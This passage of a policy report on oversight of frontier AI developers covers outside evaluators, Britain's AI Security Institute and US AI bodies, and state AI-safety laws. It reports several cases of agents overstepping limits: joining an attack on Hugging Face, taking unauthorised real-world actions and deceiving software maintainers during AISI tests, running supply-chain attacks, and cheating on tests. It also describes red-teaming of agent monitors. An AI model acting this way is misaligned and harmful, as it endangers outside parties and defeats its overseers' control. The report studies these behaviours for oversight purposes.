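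A company that copied the best commitment on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent. The gap was smaller for the other subjects, such as risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and power stations, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, most developers could improve their oversight without waiting for new research.

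These scores measure what companies write, not what they do. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Google DeepMind and Meta promised almost no outside scrutiny, yet Google and Meta took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Without a commitment, however, a company that grants such access once can refuse it the next time.

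The grading also involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, because it covered more than the frameworks. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that scored 90 for external audit.

Some of the grades are out of date. The study covered Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework. xAI weakened its framework while the study was under way. In February 2025 it had committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" show them unredacted documents. It also left out the specific danger thresholds from an earlier draft. Grok 4, released a month before the August version, had exceeded the draft's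 thresholds for cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute's index of summer 2026 is more recent, but it covers a wider range of practices, so its grades can't serve as an update.

None of the 12 companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so all of them scored zero on that criterion.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The terms of access can vary widely even between the same two organisations. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026). METR had more freedom two months later, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems.

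METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI decided which period the investigators would cover. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but not which employees had seen earlier signs or why nobody had acted on them. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. This might explain why the agents joined the attack so readily, but the investigators could not pursue it.

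Their access improved because they pointed out gaps in it. They began with about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The company then invited them back and supplied 1,196 records chosen by a broader search, some of which they already had. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

The records were so long that the investigators had to use AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view. METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An outside team is less independent than it appears if it depends on a developer's own model to examine that developer.

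OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could describe the terms of its access and say at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. METR said that nothing important was missing, except where the text noted a cut. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version contained more than 100.

METR revised the report's emphasis and tone after comments from the company. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that some of its editing and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit had much the same difficulty with the researchers whose goodwill it needed, though METR disclosed its own.

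According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need to include running every model involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI the investigators got interviews and most of the relevant records, but training was outside their remit.

### From Amodei's pledge to signed agreements

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer on behalf of an outside body, with access to the developer's unreleased models and records. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

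Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in the negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over whole reports.

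The fear of leaks had some basis. METR had disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, is often what an evaluator needs to judge the danger.

On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and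 whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Records that OpenAI supplies, and staff who agree to talk | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
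| What the company may cut | Any non-public information | Only information in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators may say about cuts | Whether important information is missing | Whether they think a cut was justified | How a cut affects their conclusions |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but the restrictions on whom METR's team may talk to are tighter. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team's six evaluators may not share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets, but it also prevents the evaluators from asking those colleagues whether they have seen a strange result before.

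METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and those at the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore veto publication of an outside review of these weapons, even though it gave new kinds of them its worst rating in February. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

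Apollo's agreement has a different weakness. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says her manager ignored a warning, there may be no document to prove it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The post's author, thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

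Employees must also feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. As in Leopold Aschenbrenner's case, outsiders can't tell who is right, but an evaluator will learn little from staff who think they could be fired for talking. A written list of what employees may tell evaluators would help both sides.

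### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no fees from the developers it evaluates. In August it reported new funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. It could therefore withstand losing a developer's goodwill better than a small consultancy could, though it would still have little to evaluate without access.

Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is in a weaker position. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator in September and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Payment alone does not make an evaluator useless, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But a harsh report from Faculty could endanger a business relationship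 worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The regulator chooses a bank's examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could reduce this problem by choosing Anthropic's embedded evaluators itself.

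Outside evaluators have already produced critical findings. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also published, on 20 October and 5 November, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Publishing findings puts some pressure on a company, but usually after it has decided. Evaluators would have more influence over a release if they could take an urgent finding straight to the board or the trust.

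### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia presented an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord also calls for internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, unlike the audits that Illinois law requires, and nobody can enforce it in court.

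The accord would fill several of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found if the signatories carried it out fully. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had made little or no commitment to a board risk committee or an outside audit. But the words "auditor or evaluator" cover two different jobs. An auditor examines whether a company's controls work, while an evaluator may test only one model for one danger. A company could hire an evaluator for a narrow test and claim to have kept its promise, even if nobody had checked how its executives respond to warnings.

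Evaluators also can't promise much certainty. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the test's specific setting. This is another reason to examine the company's controls as well as its models.

OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, and it already had a board committee for safety. Anthropic has given METR's team access, but under its published policy, risk reports go to the full board and the trust rather than to a dedicated committee. It is unclear what Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia have done since signing. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, but that was more than six months before the accord. Outsiders could judge the promise more easily if each signatory named its auditor and the directors on its committee, and published the date the auditor first reported to them.

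## Government teams that test AI models and advise ministers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models and reports the results to ministers. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read Parliament part of a letter he had received from its directors the day before. The United States has a smaller testing centre and, since October 2026, a task force close to the president. All three bodies gather evidence or coordinate policy, but none has a standing duty to argue that the worst outcome is near.

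### From a prime minister's taskforce to a departmental institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into an institute inside the science department, at first called the AI Safety Institute.

The move put a department and its ministers between the team and the prime minister, but it also meant that the team's place in government no longer depended on Sunak, who lost office eight months later. Burnham is the third prime minister the team has served.

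AISI hired quickly, taking on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and reaching more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. To compete with AI companies, it pays technical staff an allowance on top of a civil-service salary, and in 2025 it advertised senior research jobs at up to about £145,000. Figures in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) imply a budget of about $80 million a year.

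AISI says its Red Team has examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and that a Control Red Team attacks the software developers use to monitor their own agents. In July 2026 the Red Team reported that models had cheated in all of the institute's tests of hacking ability. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to hours over several generations of models.

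AISI gets access to models by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's arrangements with both governments voluntary. These arrangements give AISI more than the public gets, including early access and versions with some safety filters switched off. But a developer that disliked the findings could stop cooperating. AISI is still better placed than an evaluator that the developer pays, because the government funds it.

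### An incident in AISI's own tests

The finding AISI published in August 2026 came from its own mistake. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system that was running a hacking test. Within minutes, the testers began reviewing the AI agent's actions, and they found that it had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. They stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert.

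AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the people who maintain a public software project, and one of them recognised the deception. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The response was fast, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. It admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had made a similar error that month with the model that attacked Hugging Face. A testing team therefore needs someone to challenge its plans, for instance by asking before each test what a much more capable agent might do with open internet access.

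AISI's security staff saw the finding first, then the testers did. AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and other affected parties before publishing. It continued to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI, but in its public account AISI names no change that either company made as a result. In August OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers who run its riskier evaluations. That would address the same weakness, but the attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI enough reason to do this even without AISI's finding.

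The clearest changes were at AISI itself. Its testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route, because some agents had wrongly believed they could not. AISI's account mentions no action by ministers. The incident was embarrassing for the government that runs the institute, so publishing a detailed account is a good sign of AISI's independence.

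### GPT-6 Astra before and after its release

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it went on sale, in a simulation where it could harm nobody. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. Astra completed attacks on simulated software projects outside the limits of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits explicitly.

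These rates do not predict how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the model may have detected signs that the internet was fake. The comparison between models is more informative because it suggests the problem was growing.

AISI's testers saw this result first because OpenAI had given them the model early. OpenAI had promised in August to give government agencies early access. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, and the finding was public within about a week, when Socket discussed it in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI published its own account on 28 September.

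OpenAI released Astra despite AISI's result. It had already put the model under constant monitoring and paused some work on it, but the result cannot explain those steps because OpenAI announced them at the same time as its plans for government testing. The result may have influenced the safeguards on the public version, though there is no clear sign of that.

AISI's testing may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. AISI had measured a closely related fault weeks before the news that the model had been shelved. That outside result could have made OpenAI's executives quicker to believe their own testers, but no public evidence connects it to the decision.

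Any effect on ministers is just as hard to trace, and Help Net Security mentions none. Two months later, AISI sent ministers an argument, and they responded much more visibly.

### The letter to Burnham

AISI used to avoid arguing for particular policies. It published its first report on AI trends in December 2025 and presented it as data for decision-makers rather than as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, praised the report for offering "evidence, not speculation".

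In November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to the prime minister that they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

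No test can establish claims like these, because they combine a forecast with a judgement about what missing evidence implies. Challenge teams do this kind of work. The directors also made clear that this was their own view and said how unsure they were of it.

The letter reached Burnham on a Sunday. The next day he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

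The letter may not have changed much by itself, though few warnings travel that fast. Burnham had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, a day before the letter's date. Hackers using AI tools had disabled services at the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. Byrne, one of the MPs on the committee, notes that a parliamentary report had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier. A prime minister needs time to put together an international programme, so the letter probably gave Burnham an authority to cite for a decision he had largely made.

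AISI had also shared an unpublished test result with him before he spoke on the Monday, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. On the Tuesday AISI announced that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The model had been on sale for two weeks when AISI announced the result, although OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards.

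Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (part of the intelligence agency GCHQ), urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in light of the result. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), he also warned against treating the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a configuration fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

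AISI measures the risk of cyberattacks and another body advises on it, but AISI now does both for loss of control. It knows the subject well, but public advocacy could make developers less willing to cooperate, and staff who have predicted danger may find a reassuring result harder to accept. A small separate team with full access to AISI's evidence could argue the worst case instead. It could also challenge AISI's conclusions when they seem too pessimistic, which ministers need just as much.

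### The American centre and the Super Intelligence Force

AISI's American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press puts its allocation at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's budget.

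The centre also tests models by voluntary agreement. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then showed that an attacker could use them. OpenAI cites this as an example of how government testing makes its products safer. Staff can report findings like this directly to the engineers who can fix the flaws, without needing any politician's attention.

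Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former financial regulator, heads it. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

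The group's first task is to keep America in the lead. It must also report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The deadline is about 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. *The Task Force Is Real*, in the newsletter The White Rabbit Report, summarises a charter that Politico obtained. According to this second-hand account, the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, may extend its deadline, and must examine overregulation as well as danger.

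| | UK AI Security Institute | US testing centre | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Tests models and advises ministers | Tests models and works on standards | Coordinates federal policy and writes a report |
| Resources | About $80 million a year | About $10 million a year | Senior officials who hold other posts |
| Place in government | Inside a department, with recent direct contact with the prime minister | Inside the Commerce Department | Reportedly answers to the president and his chief of staff |

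The Force has access that the centre lacks, but it doesn't have the centre's testers. Other departments are organising themselves around the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a Justice Department group, announced in November, that serves as its main point of contact. The group was set up to coordinate prosecutions and protect American technology, so it will not supply the missing tests.

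Clayton seems unlikely to sponsor worst-case arguments. He has rejected calls for a pause and told the *Wall Street Journal*, "The risk of not being first is high." But he is unusually well placed to have his own view challenged, because the 2004 intelligence law makes the holder of his office responsible for red team analysis of the agencies' conclusions. He could ask for the strongest argument that reaching super intelligence first would itself be dangerous, and put it beside the Force's report.

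### Three proposals for a stronger challenge function

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, concentrate on how a warning gets from a company to the government. In one of their scenarios, employees fear that a new model threatens national security but do not know which official to tell. Some officials know about the danger in principle but rank it below other threats. The authors propose several remedies:

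- officials would regularly interview staff at AI companies, as regulators do in nuclear power and aviation;
- resident government auditors would work inside the companies;
- people trained to recognise an AI emergency would staff a hotline;
- a preparedness unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers;
- response plans would name the triggers that activate them, and regular drills would test the plans.

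METR and other private bodies now do some of the auditors' work, but the triggers and drills are more unusual. Most reforms help a team find or report a danger, whereas these prepare someone to act on it. A drill could be as simple as sending a realistic warning on a Saturday night and timing how long an official with authority takes to answer.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should take formal responsibility for assessing both what the worst people and states could do with the most advanced AI and the risk of losing control over a highly capable model. Zelikow, who directed the 9/11 Commission, and his co-authors argue that companies cannot do this alone, because a hostile state may build models unlike any company's and some of the evidence is secret. They therefore propose one lead institution that would work inside and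 outside the companies and guide the government's countermeasures.

They would have elected governments, not evaluators, decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing the dangers against the benefits. Governments should also have a set of options ready before AI begins to improve itself. This division of labour is sensible, but an official assessment can become the consensus that someone needs to challenge, as Israel's did before October 2023. The lead institution would therefore need a second team with access to the same evidence and the right to disagree in writing.

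The third proposal is for a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes separating the people who estimate the risk from those who manage it. At each checkpoint, a monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe. The separation is useful because engineers who have spent a year on a safeguard will tend to think that it works. If they put the danger at 1 per cent and the monitors put it at 5 per cent, the project's leaders have to find out why the estimates differ before they continue.

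Technical teams would report dangerous abilities to the leaders, internal auditors and monitors, so no single manager could suppress the news. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from a system that American agencies created in 1959 to report urgent intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

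Staff could also use a dissent channel that had to resolve their objections, not just record them. A representative would argue on their behalf to keep them anonymous, though Nemeth's experiments suggest that a stand-in would weaken the objection. Finally, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts, and nobody has tried the whole design.

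Governments could separate the job of promoting business from the job of overseeing the team that warns about AI, without taking over any company. In October 2026 the British government published Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In November, AISI's website still named the old science department. If the institute now belongs to the new department, the same ministers do both jobs.

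### Politics, secrecy and the leader's attention

A challenge team inside government may tell its sponsor what he wants to hear. The outsiders who chose Team B's members in 1976 arranged for it to do this. Burnham published AISI's letter on the day he launched a programme that the letter supported. The directors' careful hedging suggests that he did not dictate it, but their successors will know what kind of letter a prime minister finds useful. In Washington the pressure would be in the opposite direction. A government can reduce both dangers by setting the team's question before the evidence comes in and letting someone outside the leader's office choose the team's members.

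Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing how to build a weapon would help people build one. But secrecy also makes neglect easy to hide. AISI handled its July incident well by publishing a summary and a technical report and planning an outside review by METR. For warnings that must stay secret, the government could publish only the dates of each warning and the minister's reply, and show the full text to a few MPs with security clearance. A minister could still send a reply with no substance, but those MPs would see it.

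The hardest problem is that a leader may not be interested. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the one binding federal rule aimed at frontier AI, which made companies share their safety tests with the government, ended when a new president took office in January 2025. Burnham's cabinet committee could disappear as quickly under a successor.

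AISI's history suggests a partial answer. Its department has kept the team going through changes of prime minister, but could not guarantee that any of them would listen. The institute also needs the right to write to the prime minister without a minister's permission, and someone outside the government who can ask what the prime minister did in response. Burnham read out the letter when an MP asked him a question. If the Liaison Committee held an annual hearing on AISI's warnings, a less interested prime minister would have to answer too.

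## Legal duties to pass warnings upward and outward

Most of the routes described so far depend on goodwill, because a developer can drop its promise to hear its red team. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger, and to pass those reports to the company's directors every quarter. New York and Illinois will add their own laws on 1 January 2027, and the European Union already requires reports of serious incidents. Under these laws, a warning can reach the right people, but they are rarely required to act on it. Most of these laws would probably not have applied when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026.

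### Whom California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter 2024 bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

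The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
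- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This plainly includes members of a testing team, but may not include an engineer who maintains servers and happens to notice an agent contacting a strange website. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that all employees can most likely use the anonymous channel to report a breach of the law, but that only covered employees can use it to report a catastrophic danger. The definition also seems to exclude an embedded evaluator from METR, because she is not the developer's employee.

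Under SB 53, the danger must also be "specific and substantial". A tester who has watched a safeguard fail can meet that standard. A challenge team may find it harder, because it often argues that a whole approach rests on a bad assumption. The letter from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute to the prime minister was a serious warning, but it might have been too general to qualify.

### From the anonymous channel to the directors

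A covered employee at a large developer needs only to believe in good faith that the danger exists before reporting it. The company must then update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

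This design is stronger than the CIA's proposed "challenge" memos of 1974, which required no reply. But a quarter is a long time at an AI developer. Suppose a tester finds in January 2027 that a new model's safeguard against helping with biological weapons fails, and the company plans to release the model in March.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company sends its directors the reports it has received so far | Delivery at least once a quarter |
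| 5 January | The tester reports the failed safeguard anonymously | A reasonable process for receiving her report |
| 5 February | She learns that managers are investigating | A monthly update |
| 5 March | She learns that managers have decided to do nothing | A monthly update, which may state that the company took no action |
| 15 March | The company releases the model | A published summary of its risk assessments, but no answer to her objection |
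| 30 June | The directors receive her report and the managers' response | Delivery by the end of the second quarter |

The directors receive the warning 176 days after she gave it and 107 days after the release. This assumes "each quarter" means each calendar quarter. If it means every three months, the deadline would be 4 April, still after the release. A company can report sooner, and a sensible one would send an urgent report the same day, but the act does not require it.

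Even if the directors receive the report promptly, they do not have to discuss it, reply to it or give reasons for disagreeing. The tester is entitled to no response except the monthly updates, which come from the company, so the managers she criticised may write them.

### When a company must act

SB 53 can force action indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the developer in the example had promised in its framework not to release a model with a failed safeguard, the release on 15 March would break the law.

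The company could avoid this by changing the framework first. The act gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could apparently drop the promise on 14 March and not tell the public until 13 April. The $1 million penalty is also small, at less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, which is more than $500 million.

A law that enforces written promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its unconditional commitment to hold back inadequately protected models. The company gave other reasons for the change, and nothing shows that the law influenced it, but the state can no longer enforce that commitment.

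The ban on false statements may help a red team more. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the company in the example announced that its safeguards had passed every test, the tester's report would be evidence that it knew otherwise. A written warning can therefore limit what executives say about a model, even if it doesn't stop them from releasing it.

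### Protection from retaliation

A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, or punish her for doing so. If she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This matters when the employer gives a separate reason for a dismissal, as in the dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo. A court can also order a developer to stop retaliating before the case is over, and it must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak.

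The act protects her only if she tells the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over her, or covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so this part of the act might give little help to the two researchers who believe that OpenAI dismissed them over their communications with evaluators. However, SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects some other reports of lawbreaking.

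The $1 million penalty does not cover a failure to run the anonymous channel or deliver its contents. Employees can sue over a violation, and a court can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. But an employee who reported anonymously may not want to sue over a missing monthly update, because suing would reveal her identity.

### Telling the state

A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

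- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

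Only the fourth kind does not require actual harm, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. The exclusion is sensible, because a developer that had to report every successful test might run fewer tests. But it means most red-team findings never trigger a report.

Large developers must separately send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A red team's objection might appear in a summary if managers included it in the assessment.

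If the model in the example deceived the company's monitors during ordinary work, and the company discovered this on 20 January, it would have to tell the state by 4 February. The act sets no deadline for telling the company's own directors.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York copied most of California's definitions but shortened the reporting deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

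Reports will go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules requiring more information, so New York could later require reports of less serious incidents. But the final act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains. The act speeds up the company's report to the state but does not help an employee who must first persuade her managers that there is something to report.

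Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, combines the shorter deadline with protection for staff. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law's confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced internal reporting duties among the features that distinguish Illinois from the other two states.

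The larger innovation is a compulsory yearly audit from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, cited here as it stood before the governor signed it, gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has named and empowered senior people to carry them out. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

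The company may pay the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Depending on how officials interpret "financial interest", this rule could exclude a firm like Faculty, whose owner runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The audit would cover some of what an internal audit does, but the bill does not require the auditor to report to the company's board. The auditor judges only whether the company has complied with the act, not whether a model is safe to release.

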